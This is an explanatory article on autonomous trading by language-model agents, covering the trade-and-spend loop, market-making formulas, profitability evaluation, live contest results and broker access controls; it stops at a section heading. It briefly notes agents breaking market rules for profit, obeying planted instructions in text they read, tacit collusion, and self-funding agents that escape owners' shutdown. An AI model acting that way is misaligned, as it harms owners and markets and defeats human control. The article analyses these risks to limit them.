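# Autonomous trading by language models: how the profit loop works and how to limit it

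## How a model turns live prices into trades and proceeds into purchases

In autonomous trading by language models, software buys and sells shares, cryptocurrencies and other assets based on a language model's decisions. A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can only comment on a market. To trade, it needs other software to supply live prices and send its decisions to a broker or crypto exchange. If that software can also make payments, the model can spend the proceeds on market data, computing time or anything else sold online. The profit loop is this repeated cycle of reading prices, trading, collecting proceeds and spending or reinvesting them.

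A trading agent is software in which a language model chooses trades and places them through tools, without a person approving each trade. A tool is a function, such as "get price" or "place order", that the model can call by name and ordinary software carries out.

The idea of judging an AI by the money it makes became widely known in 2023, when Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. His test would give an AI 100,000 dollars and ask it to turn them into a million. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), the AI would do this through commerce rather than trading. It would invent a product, plan how to sell it online, find manufacturers and list the item. Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years. Trading needs no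 product, manufacturer or customers, so it is easier to attempt, though not necessarily easier to do well.

Programs were trading, and researchers had designed ways for software agents to pay for things, long before language models existed. According to *SoK*, a survey of security in this field (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), what is new is the combination of payment with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks written in ordinary language. DX Research Group first ran a simulated market in which 36,651 agents traded a worthless currency, and then a 21-day event with real ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,505 agents traded about 20 million dollars' worth in that event. Since 2026, several brokers and crypto exchanges have sold parts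 of such systems to ordinary customers.

### What counts as a trading agent

Other kinds of financial software look much like a trading agent from the outside but differ from it in who chooses the trade and who releases the order.

| Software | Who or what chooses the trade | How the order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule trading program | Rules that a programmer wrote in advance | The program sends it |
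| Adviser that cannot trade | A person, after reading the model's advice | The person sends it |
| Assistant with confirmation | The model proposes, a person decides | The software sends it after the person confirms |
| Trading agent | The model | The software sends it without confirmation |

Mao and colleagues set nearly the same boundary. Their "autonomous financial agent" holds assets or the means to pay, plans and executes transactions on its own, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and payment networks. They also grade autonomy from 0 to 3. At level 0, the software advises and people act. At level 1, it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2, it trades freely within a policy, and people periodically review the results. At level 3, people set only the goal and the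 constraints.

One product can move between these levels. An assistant that asks for confirmation becomes a trading agent when its owner turns confirmation off, even though the model and broker stay the same. Anyone who supervises such a product should therefore check whether an order can reach the market before a person has seen it, because this can't be determined from the product's name.

Some researchers define the field differently. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines it by the power to move money, which may include a plain script that can spend from a wallet but excludes a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) has a stricter definition, under which an agentic system must also form its own goals, learn as it goes and coordinate with others. The agents in the DX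 event moved real money but would not have met this stricter definition, because their model and prompt template stayed the same for 21 days and they could not message one another.

Gong's boundary is more useful for setting limits, since a cap on an account works the same way whatever software controls the account. The definition should still include the language model, because the model takes its instructions from text, and the text in a trading prompt can come from the owner, a news site, a stranger or the model's own earlier mistakes.

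### One cycle, from price to purchase

Barton and colleagues logged the path from the owner's instructions to the settled trade, so their event is a good example. Each owner deposited ether into a vault, an account controlled by a program on the blockchain. The agent could trade 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends almost entirely on attention. Owners could set a strategy, pause the agent or withdraw money, but not pick individual trades.

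A timer starts each cycle, because the model produces text only when other software calls it. In the DX event, the software called the model every four to five minutes and fetched the latest prices before each call. In other designs, the model requests prices itself through a tool, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which models call outside services such as a broker's ordering system. On an exchange, the reply contains at least a bid, the price at which someone offers to buy, and an ask, the price at which someone offers to sell. The gap between them is the spread, which a trader loses by buying at the ask and selling straight back at the bid.

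The software then writes the model's prompt, which commonly has two parts. Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade* puts the strategy in a system prompt and the market information in a user prompt. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) uses paper trading, which is simulated trading at real prices with no money at stake. Its market information consists of the agent's current holdings, the latest prices and summaries of recent news. The DX prompt also contained the owner's written instructions, the positions of five sliders for settings such as trade size and holding style, a record of recent actions and the time.

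The model doesn't write this text, and small changes to it can change the trades. Before the launch, Barton and colleagues moved a single sentence, which stated that every trade cost 2.3% in fees. With the same model, wording and market, the model cited the sentence in 3% of its reasoning when it was in the eighth paragraph and 74% when it was in the first. Fees at one stage accounted for 32.5% of the agents' decisions to hold off, but that share fell below 10% after the team put the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10 to 50%. These effects are the main reason to look beyond the model to the operating layer, which is the software around it: its settings, the data it receives, its tools and the path its orders take.

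Next the model writes its answer, the only step that is entirely its own. In the DX event, each answer had to contain exactly one action (buy, sell or observe), and for a purchase the model also chose the token and the share of the available ether to spend. In LiveTradeBench, the model gives target percentages and the software works out the trades. Suppose an account holds 6,000 dollars in cash and 40 shares at 100 dollars each, and the model answers "60% shares, 40% cash". The account is worth 10,000 dollars, so 6,000 should be in shares, and the software buys 20 more. If the price has risen to 102 dollars by the time of the trade, the software buys only 19.3.

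The model acts by writing a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format. For shares, the arguments would include which share, whether to buy or sell, how many, and the kind of order. A market order trades at the best price available, while a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and may have to wait. At this point the order is still only text. Other software has to read it, and that software should hold the key or password that makes the order valid.

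After the model makes a tool call, automatic checks called pre-trade controls can reject the order before it reaches the market. The DX software checked that the token was on the permitted list, that the vault held enough money, and that the price would not slip too far between the order and its execution. The agent also traded under a restricted role that let it submit swaps of one token for another but not withdraw funds, alter settings or change the owner. A broker adds its own checks, for instance on the customer's cash. The model cannot switch off any of these checks unless someone has given it a tool to do so.

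Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of the transactions that passed the checks settled. That figure excludes answers the checks rejected, and a trade that settles can still lose money. In a separate in-house test, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude model raised the share of correctly built swaps from 87% to 96%, and better software around the model raised it to 99.9%. These figures come from the system's own developer, but they fit the experiment with the fee sentence in suggesting that reliability depends heavily on the operating layer.

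A fill is the execution of all or part of an order. A stock exchange fills the waiting order with the best price first and, if prices are equal, the one that arrived earliest. The DX trades went to pools of tokens, where a formula sets the price. Either way, the model receives confirmation of the fill afterwards. Each DX swap carried a 2.3% fee. An agent that bought a token and later sold it paid the fee twice, so the price had to rise by about 4.8% for the owner to break even.

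Settlement is the exchange of the asset for the money. On a blockchain, the fill and settlement happen together, and nobody can reverse them. Shares in the United States settle one business day after the fill. The venue's rules set this timing, so an agent cannot choose to spend its proceeds sooner.

To complete the profit loop, money has to leave the trading account. In the DX event only the owner could withdraw it, so every cycle needed a person. If the owner gives the agent a card, a bank connection or a wallet, the agent can spend without that person. It then buys much as it trades. The model writes a tool call with a payee and an amount, and the software pays by card or through a payment protocol such as x402. With x402, a website responds to a request with a price that software can pay on the spot. The safeguard is a spending limit, which the account, card or wallet enforces whatever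 the model writes. Gong describes agents that buy market data from one service, analysis from a second and execution from a third. A self-funding agent is one whose income covers the cost of its own computing and services.

When the timer fires again, the model keeps nothing from the last call, so the software has to put any information the model still needs into the next prompt. Barton and colleagues kept this record short and structured because older text often did harm. Prices and instructions had changed since it was written, and the model was more likely to state things that were no longer true. The longest-running agents went through more than 6,000 cycles. Most cycles ended without a trade, and 7.5 million calls to the model led to roughly 300,000 actions on the blockchain, or one for every 25 calls.

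### How a market maker computes a bid and an ask

The agents in the DX event bought a token in the hope that its price would rise, and gained or lost with the price. A market maker instead posts both a bid and an ask and hopes to earn the spread repeatedly, without predicting where the price will go. If its quotes sit evenly around the market price while bitcoin falls, people keep selling to it, and it builds up an inventory of bitcoin that is losing value. Hummingbot's *Guide to the Avellaneda & Stoikov Strategy* uses this case to explain why a market maker should shift its prices according to its inventory.

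The strategy comes from Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*. The market maker first computes a centre price:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

The mid-price, s, is halfway between the best bid and the best ask. The inventory, q, is the number of units the market maker holds, and is negative if it has sold units that it must later buy back. Volatility, σ, is how much the price typically moves in one unit of time. The parameter γ measures how much the market maker dislikes risk, and T − t is the time left until it closes its books. The result, r, is what the asset is worth to the market maker, given its inventory. When it holds many units, r is below the mid-price, which makes the market maker's ask attractive to buyers and its bid unattractive to sellers.

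The distance between the bid and the ask follows from a separate formula:

spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/κ)

Half of this spread goes on each side of r. The only new symbol is κ, which measures how quickly the fill rate falls as a quote moves away from the mid-price. Avellaneda and Stoikov assume that a quote at distance δ receives fills at a rate of Ae^(−κδ), where A is the rate for a quote at the mid-price. The term γσ²(T − t) compensates the market maker for the risk of holding one more unit. The logarithmic term (ln is the natural logarithm) accounts for the fact that a quote further out earns more from each fill but gets fewer fills. For a trader who is nearly indifferent to risk, this term is about 2/κ, the spread that maximizes margin times number of fills. Both formulas are approximate solutions to a harder equation.

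If s = 100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1, κ = 1.5 and T − t = 1, and the market maker starts with no inventory, the centre price is 100. The risk part of the spread is 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.40 and the logarithmic part is 20 × ln(1.0667) = 1.29, so the total spread is 1.69. The quotes are 99.15 and 100.85.

Now someone sells the market maker one unit at 99.15. With q = 1, the centre price drops by 0.40 to 99.60. The spread stays the same width, so the new quotes are 98.75 and 100.45. If a buyer takes the ask before the market price moves, the market maker has bought at 99.15 and sold at 100.45, earning 1.30 before fees. Without rounding, the gain is 1.29, which equals the logarithmic part of the spread. The market maker gave up the remaining 0.40 of the spread when it lowered its ask to get rid of the unit.

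Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulations with these parameters, comparing the strategy with a trader that kept its quotes centred on the market price whatever it held. Shifting the centre price made profits steadier but slightly lower on average. The strategy earned an average of 65.0 with a standard deviation of 6.6, while the other trader earned 68.4 with a standard deviation of 12.7.

None of this requires a language model. Hummingbot, an open-source trading bot, runs the formulas as a fixed-rule program. Avellaneda and Stoikov assume that the market maker can update its quotes continuously and at no cost, an assumption that suits such a program far better than a language model.

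### Why slow quotes lose money

A quote becomes stale when the market moves before the market maker updates it. In the example, suppose news lifts the mid-price from 100 to 102 just after the market maker posts its ask of 100.85. A program would recompute the ask as 102.85, but until it replaces the old quote, anyone can pay 100.85 for something worth 102. The market maker loses 1.15 on that sale, nearly as much as it earns on a successful purchase and resale.

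Fast traders look for stale quotes, a practice known as sniping. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured it in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021), using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. The data included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. For the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, traders raced for a stale quote 537 times a day, about once a minute. The winner typically led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Each race was worth about two pounds, but races made up about a fifth of all trading. A model that decides every four or five minutes would leave its quotes standing through four or five races between decisions. Not every race would involve its quotes, but the model would be too slow to win any of them.

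Faster models would not close the speed gap with specialised trading hardware. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, puts that hardware's fastest reaction at 13.9 billionths of a second. A language model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds for each decision in a trading simulation, at least fifty million times as long.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the general difficulty in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*. A decision's reward depends on the market when the decision arrives, and by then the market has changed from what the model saw. Faster models got better prices in their simulated exchange, but they wrote that advantage into the simulation's rules, so the result doesn't measure how much speed helps on a real exchange. Their more informative finding is that, past a certain point, shrinking a model to make it faster reduced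 its earnings, because small models misread the price patterns.

Wider quotes give a slow market maker some protection but drive away business. In the worked example, doubling the distance from the mid-price from 0.85 to 1.69 would cut the number of fills by 72%. Slow firms can still make markets. In the London data, firms outside the six most active racers had posted about 58% of the quotes taken in races. Aquilina and colleagues also describe a theoretical market in which slow firms post quotes alongside fast ones. The slow firms lose every race over their own quotes and make no profit overall.

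Delay matters much less to an agent that takes positions. If it expects a share to rise over the coming week, buying four minutes late usually costs little. This is probably a large part of why most language-model agents take positions rather than make markets, although an agent that chooses between buying and selling is also easier to build and score. Yu and colleagues find that most language-model systems for stocks choose between buy, hold and sell for one asset at a time. Lopez-Lira put language-model market makers into a simulated stock market that collects each round's orders and clears them together at the end, because the models answer too slowly for continuous matching. On a real exchange, it would be more plausible for a fixed-rule program to move the quotes and for a language model to occasionally adjust γ or stop the program.

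### Three kinds of harm

The owner can lose money if the agent trades badly, pays more in fees than it earns, or obeys an instruction that an attacker has planted in the text it receives. Leverage, which means trading a larger sum than the owner has put up, makes these losses worse. It also brings the risk of liquidation, the forced closing of a position when losses use up the owner's own money. An owner who puts up $1,000 and buys $10,000 worth of shares loses the whole $1,000 if the shares fall 10%.

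Trading agents can also harm the market, including people who never chose to use an agent. A model with a profit goal may break market rules to reach it. Many agents that receive the same prices may also make the same trade at the same time, which is called herding. Aldridge and colleagues count such correlated behaviour among the threats to financial stability. Another risk is tacit collusion, in which traders hold prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication between them.

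Finally, people can lose control over the agent. The usual remedy is a kill switch, which cancels the agent's open orders and blocks new ones but doesn't affect money or passwords the agent holds elsewhere. A cruder remedy is for owners to stop paying for the computers the agent runs on, but that would not work on an agent that funds itself.

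## How to tell whether a trading agent makes money

A claim that a trading agent makes money usually gives only an opening balance, a closing balance and the time between them, which isn't enough to tell whether the agent trades well. The gain may be less than the owner paid for the model, it may be smaller than the gain from simply holding the same asset, or it may come from one large, lucky bet. In the public tests with real money, most agents lost money even before counting the cost of the model.

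### Costs that the balance leaves out

Alpha Arena is a public contest in which the startup Nof1 gives language models real money to trade with. In its first season, six models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset, never expire and allow leverage. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* documents one trade by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in enough detail to calculate the trade's costs.

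On 19 October 2025, Claude's account was worth about 10,259 dollars. Bitcoin's mid-price was 107,982.50 dollars when the software called the model, and the model ordered 0.62 bitcoin. The order filled at 108,026 dollars. Slippage, the difference between the price at decision and the price at fill, was 43.50 dollars per bitcoin, or about 27 dollars on this purchase.

The position was worth about $67,000, more than six times the whole account, and exchanges charge fees on the full position. At 5.5 basis points (0.055%) for each purchase or sale, buying the position and later selling it would cost about $75, or 0.7% of the account. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) used this rate in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* to compare trades from periods with different fees. Nof1 may have paid a different rate.

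Holders of perpetual futures also pay or receive funding, a regular payment between traders who bet on a rise and traders who bet on a fall. The cost of running the model is a separate expense that doesn't appear on any exchange statement.

Paper trading can be even more misleading. The agents that Barton and colleagues studied in mid-2026 mostly traded on paper, at prices from the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. The simulation didn't charge for slippage or funding, and it liquidated failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have, so the same trades would probably have done worse with real money.

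### Holding the same asset at the same risk

Claude's bitcoin position closed automatically at 111,000 dollars, about 16 hours after it opened. Bitcoin had risen 2.8%, while the account gained about 1,840 dollars, or 18%. Leverage accounts for the whole difference. Anyone who bought bitcoin at the same moment with the same leverage would have made the same gain without a language model. Claude's account finished the season at 5,799 dollars.

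A fair test therefore compares the agent with someone who held the same asset and took the same risk. Suppose a share rises by 10% and an agent that borrows enough to double its investment gains 18% on its own money. The agent has beaten an ordinary shareholder, but a shareholder who borrowed as much would have gained about 20%, so the agent's trading cost its owner about two percentage points.

The usual way to adjust for risk is the Sharpe ratio:

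Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free return is what the money would earn in something like short-term government debt, and the standard deviation measures how widely the returns vary. Doubling the leverage doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so an agent can't improve its ratio just by betting more. The ratio can still be misleadingly high for a strategy that makes small steady gains and occasionally loses everything, if the large loss hasn't happened yet. It also helps to check the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from a peak in the account to a later low.

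### Enough independent days

Even a good ratio can be luck if the record is short. If an agent's daily returns average m and have a standard deviation of s, the uncertainty in that average after n days is roughly s/√n. A common rule asks for an average at least twice as large as its uncertainty, which requires

n ≥ (2s/m)²

An agent that earns an average of 0.1% a day, with a standard deviation of 2%, needs 1,600 trading days to meet this rule. That is more than four years, even in crypto markets, which trade every day. An agent that earns 1% a day with the same standard deviation needs only 16 days, but almost nobody earns that much for long. Tests that last a few weeks can therefore identify only extremely good or extremely bad agents.

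Making more trades doesn't solve the problem. If an agent buys ten cryptocurrencies on a morning when the whole market rises, its ten gains come from one piece of luck. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as separate evidence made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. After retracting three of their earlier results, they switched to counting market days instead.

They also measured how much luck in the timing of decisions affects an agent's results, by running pairs of agents with identical instructions on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one agent lost 88 dollars and the other gained 21. In another, one gained 9 dollars and the other lost 75. A difference of this size between two models would therefore not show that either is better. Before comparing an agent with any other, it is best to run several copies of it and see how far apart they finish.

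Testers should fix the length of the test in advance. One of the group's p-values (the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect) rose from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then fell to 0.0277 as data came in. Someone who stopped at the first or last reading would have reported a real effect.

Backtests, which apply a strategy to past prices, are an especially unreliable way to get more days of results for a language model, because its training text may describe what happened next. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* gives the example of a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, the month of the pandemic crash. AI also makes backtests very easy to produce. In *Brave New Backtest*, the trader Kris Longmore (2026) argues that this leads to more false discoveries, since anyone who tries enough strategies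 will find one that would have worked.

### One winner among many agents

The same problem arises when many agents compete. If 20 agents with no skill each have a 5% chance of an impressive result, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a contest of that size will usually produce an impressive winner even if none of the agents can trade well.

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 contests and benchmarks in which AI models traded in or forecast markets. According to Business Standard, at least one model made money in each of the 11, but the median model was profitable in only two. A vendor could therefore have found a profitable model to advertise in any of them.

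An agent that outperforms others is more convincing if it does so again on new days. When Barton and colleagues ranked their agents over one period and again over the next, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.018, so picking the first period's best agents would have been no better than picking at random.

### What the live tests found

Four projects have tested language models on live prices and published results in some detail. Nof1 has run two seasons of Alpha Arena. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports on Agent Market Arena, and Yu and colleagues report on LiveTradeBench. Hong Kong University's business school runs Agentic Trader and announced its first results in July 2026 in *Testing AI in the Real World*.

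| Test | Dates | Agents and markets | Money | Final results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 18 October to 3 November 2025 | 6 models; futures on 6 cryptocurrencies | Real, $10,000 each | 2 of 6 gained; the group lost 30% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | Two weeks ending in early December 2025 | 8 models in 4 contests; US technology shares | Real, $10,000 per model and contest | 6 of 32 results were gains; the group lost about a third |
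| Agent Market Arena | 1 August to 30 September 2025 | 4 agent designs, each with 5 models; 2 shares and 2 cryptocurrencies | Simulated | 23 of 80 results beat holding the asset |
| LiveTradeBench | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | 21 models; 15 US shares and 10 prediction markets | Simulated | All gained on shares; 17 of 21 lost on prediction markets |
| Agentic Trader | Six weeks from April 2026 | 10 models; currencies, a share index and precious metals | $100,000 each; not stated whether real | From a gain of 9.9% to a loss of 15.1% |

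In the first season of Alpha Arena, the models received prices and technical indicators but no news, and made a decision every two to three minutes. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok and $4,126 for GPT-5.

According to AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025), DeepSeek's account peaked above 23,000 dollars on 27 October, a week before the contest ended, with Qwen close behind. Two days later, all six accounts dropped sharply. DeepSeek finished the season with a drawdown of at least 54% from its peak. An article written on 27 October could truthfully have reported that a language model had more than doubled its money in ten days.

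Nof1 acknowledged that the season was short, the sample was small and early successes might be luck. Its tests also showed that minor changes to the prompt could change the models' behaviour considerably. The final ranking therefore reflects how well each model happened to suit one prompt, as well as how well it trades.

Season 1.5 moved to American technology shares and ran four contests with different instructions, such as trading defensively, using high leverage or taking account of rivals' results. Grok 4.20 gained 12% on average and made money in all four contests, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models had two profitable results out of 28 and lost roughly 40% on average.

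Grok's record is the best evidence of skill in any of these tests. If each result had an independent 6-in-32 chance of being a gain, the chance of any of the eight models making a gain in all four contests would be about 1%. But the four results weren't independent, because the same model traded the same kind of shares in the same two weeks. If Grok favoured the right shares or traded less, that habit would have helped it in every contest. It placed 158 trades in the contest where it did best, while Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt. Qwen won season 1 but did not finish in the top three this time, although the market and some of the models had changed.

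The simulated tests are harder to interpret. In a two-month test by Qian and colleagues, holding Tesla shares returned 46.9%, while the best agent returned 40.8%. The agent had a slightly better Sharpe ratio, 6.47 against 6.00, but two months is far too short to establish such a small difference. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that language-model agents can "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies".

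They also tested the 20 combinations of four agent designs and five models on the other assets. None beat holding Tesla, two beat holding bitcoin and five beat holding ether, all of which rose over the period. But 16 beat holding BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell by 6.9%. An agent that spends part of its time out of the market, or betting against it, will produce roughly this pattern without any ability to predict prices.

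Other details make these figures weaker evidence. All five wins on ether came from one design, which returned exactly 39.66% with every model, so they count as one result. The published formula for daily returns deducts no fees. It also counts an agent's return as zero on any day it answers "hold", even if it owns the asset, which would understate its gains in a rising market.

LiveTradeBench also shows how much the market matters. All 21 models gained between 1.8% and 6.3% on shares before fees, probably because they traded the same list of shares and those shares went up. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as an interest-rate rise, 17 of the models lost money, and the worst lost 58%. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket. The models' Sharpe ratios in one market had almost no correlation with their ratios in the other.

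Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models were guessing by replacing each day's holdings with the model's holdings from several days before. If the choices were random, the delay should make no difference. On Polymarket it reduced returns by about two percentage points, so the models were responding to current information, although they still mostly lost money. With shares, two-day-old holdings did as well as current ones.

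In Agentic Trader, Qwen gained nearly 10%, and Kimi and Seed also made money. GLM and GPT roughly broke even, Claude and MiniMax had substantial losses, and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, but HKU Business School found that neither more trading nor more risk reliably led to higher returns. In its announcement, the school names Qwen as the winner in the main findings but Kimi in a passage on risk. It also describes the six weeks as only a snapshot.

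The newest models in these tests were released by April 2026. No public live test with final results appears to cover a model released in the second half of 2026. In May 2026, Business Standard reported that Nof1 was preparing a second full season of Alpha Arena that would let models search the web, use more data and think for longer. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a later Chinese overview that says the contest used real money, still lists only two seasons.

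### What an agent must earn to cover its costs

An agent that makes money on its trades can still lose money for its owner if the model costs too much to run. The break-even return is simple to compute:

required daily return = daily running cost / capital

Barton and colleagues recorded 416 trading situations and had several models decide what to do in each. Running the full set cost $8.25 with Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about 2 cents and 49 cents per decision. An agent that decides every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day, which cost about $1.90 with qwen3.7-plus and $47 with Claude Fable 5.

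| Capital | Required daily return with the cheaper model | Required daily return with the more expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.19% | 4.7% |
| $10,000 | 0.019% | 0.47% |
| $100,000 | 0.0019% | 0.047% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0047% |

Over a year, the cheaper model would use up 7% of a 10,000-dollar account, about as much as many investors hope to earn from shares. The more expensive model would cost 17,150 dollars, so the agent would have to earn 172% on the account to cover that cost. The same model would cost about 280 dollars a day at Alpha Arena's pace of one decision every two to three minutes, and less than 3 dollars a day at one decision every four hours.

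In the replay, the more expensive model didn't make better decisions. The researchers measured how far each choice fell short of the best trade available at the time. The average shortfall for the three models they compared was between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points, a difference well within the margin of error. The replay covered only seven days and involved no live trading, so it can't show that the models would earn the same in a real account. But anyone who wants to pay 25 times as much for a model still needs evidence that it trades better.

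The same calculation should include trading costs. If the agent opens and closes one 25,000-dollar position a day at 5.5 basis points each way, it pays 27.50 dollars in fees. On a 10,000-dollar account, this raises the required daily return with the cheaper model from 0.019% to 0.29%. If the model is already cheap, trading less often may save far more than switching to an even cheaper one.

### Why competition should remove easy profits

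Competition is a general reason to doubt that a publicly available model can trade profitably on public information. Suppose a model reads the news and correctly concludes that a share priced at 100 dollars is worth 102. Anyone else can rent the same model for a few cents and reach the same conclusion. They all buy, the price rises towards 102, and the opportunity disappears. The profit goes to whoever acted first or knew something the others did not. The efficient-market hypothesis is the idea that prices already reflect available information.

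Longmore thinks language models can't answer the question "who pays you and why?" A trader who beats the market does so at the expense of other traders, and there should be some reason why they keep accepting the loss. Professional investors also find it hard to beat the market, and most actively managed funds do worse than it.

The hypothesis can't be completely true. If research never paid, nobody would do it, and prices would stop reflecting what it reveals. Small profits that are expensive to find are a more reasonable expectation than no profits at all. The live tests are consistent with this, and so is the finding that the two fleets of agents run by DX Research Group showed no trading edge.

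An agent could work in small or neglected markets. A profit of 20 dollars a day is negligible to a large fund, but it would pay for the cheaper model ten times over. This reasoning is sound, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Most models lost money on Polymarket. *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also lost money on bets in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Both markets attract many skilled bettors, though, so a proper test would need a more obscure market, where even small orders may move the price against the agent.

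The evidence for falling model costs is stronger, because the replay shows a 25-fold difference in price with no measurable loss of quality. But lower costs only help an agent whose trades already make money. The models in Alpha Arena would have lost most of what they lost even if they had been free to run. Cheaper models also let competitors pursue smaller opportunities and compete those away too.

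Better models might find opportunities that current ones miss. Doug Clinton, whose firm Intelligent Alpha runs a fund driven by language models, told Business Standard that models tend to get better at predicting company earnings with each release. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT was right about the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. Clinton has a commercial interest in this claim, and a correct earnings forecast makes no money if the share price already reflects it. In LiveTradeBench, a model's score on a popular general ranking had almost no relation to its return on shares (a correlation of 0.054), and on Polymarket the higher-ranked models tended to do worse (−0.38). An advantage over other traders also requires a better model than theirs, which is hard to keep when everyone can rent the same models.

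Better data, software and execution may matter more than a better model. Moran expects the same agents to do better at a leading hedge fund, which would give them private research and faster execution. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, argues that language models can't make money without sophisticated software and data, though his company sells software for building trading agents. Neither claim has been publicly tested.

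A successful trader would also have little reason to publish. Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, has seen no trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects the first people to build one to keep quiet about it. The public record is therefore stronger evidence about the agents ordinary customers can buy than about any that well-funded firms may be running in private.

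Competition also doesn't eliminate illegal profits, such as those from inside information, because law-abiding traders don't pursue them. None of the four live tests was designed to measure how much an agent could earn that way.

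## Choosing what the agent may reach and how much it may spend

Even without knowing in advance whether an agent will trade well, its owner can limit how much it can lose by choosing which accounts it can read, which orders it can send and how much money it can pay out. The brokers IG, Interactive Brokers, Robinhood and Public, the German bank Scalable Capital and the crypto exchange Coinbase all let customers connect an AI agent, but they differ widely in what they let it do.

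| Access | What the agent can do | What it cannot do | Offered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | See prices, holdings and past trades | Trade or pay | IG |
| Draft orders | Prepare an order for a person to approve | Send the order itself | Interactive Brokers (by default), Scalable Capital |
| Trade in a separate account | Buy and sell with the money in that account | Trade in the owner's other accounts or pay anyone | Robinhood, Interactive Brokers (as an option) |
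| Trade and pay | Trade and transfer money | Make transfers that the firm or the owner has ruled out | Public |
| Hold the keys to a wallet | Trade, spend or give away everything in the wallet | Reach money outside the wallet | Coinbase, with limits |

These products change quickly. *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026) used funded accounts to test connections at seven American brokers. All seven changed their offering between the end of July and the start of November.

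### Reading an account and drafting orders

IG's *Your trades, inside your AI* describes a read-only connection to ChatGPT for the broker's Australian customers. ChatGPT can read prices, open positions and transaction history, but it can't place or change orders, or access payment details or identity documents. The Indian broker Zerodha has offered a similar connection that can't place orders.

Read-only access prevents the agent from losing money directly, but it can still expose private information. Robinhood (2026) warns customers that data shared with an AI provider leaves the broker's security environment and comes under the provider's terms. If the agent can also send messages or open web pages, it could pass the data to someone else. Granting read access one account at a time, as Interactive Brokers does, is therefore safer. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that an agent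 can read all of the customer's accounts, including the account numbers, but can trade in only one.

An agent that drafts orders is more useful and only slightly more dangerous. Interactive Brokers (2026) launched its connection on 1 June and promised that the client approves every trade. The agent's draft appears under a separate tab on the broker's platform, where the client can reject it or open it as an order. If an attacker hides a false instruction in a document the agent reads, the agent may draft a bad order, but it can't place it.

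Scalable Capital (2026) introduced a similar arrangement in August. Customers approve trades and savings plans before execution, and can make deposits and withdrawals only through the bank's website and app. According to Scalable Capital's *MCP & CLI for AI agents*, customers can also choose read-only, restricted or full access, and agents never handle payments.

It matters who gives the approval. At the broker tastytrade, an agent must do a dry run before placing an order. The dry run produces a confirmation token that lasts 60 seconds and works only for that exact order, so an agent can't preview an order for one share and then use the token to buy a thousand. But as Inskip points out, the agent can obtain and use the token without involving a person.

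The same broker can also offer different levels of access through different connections. Since 29 September, Webull's hosted server has required customers to confirm each order in Webull, but the software customers run on their own computers still lets an agent trade without confirmation. Anyone checking an agent's access needs to know which connection the customer uses, as well as which broker.

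Approval helps only if the person notices the mistake. Inskip asked Claude to draft a trade that would profit if an oil fund rose from about $128 to $140 within two weeks. Claude chose options that expired a week later than the alternative because they gave "an extra week of time for the same cost". For this trade, the extra week was a disadvantage. If the fund had reached $140 on 13 August, the options Claude chose would have been worth about $6.30 per share, compared with $8.30 for the ones that expired earlier. Someone who didn't understand options could easily have approved the draft.

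### Trading in a separate account

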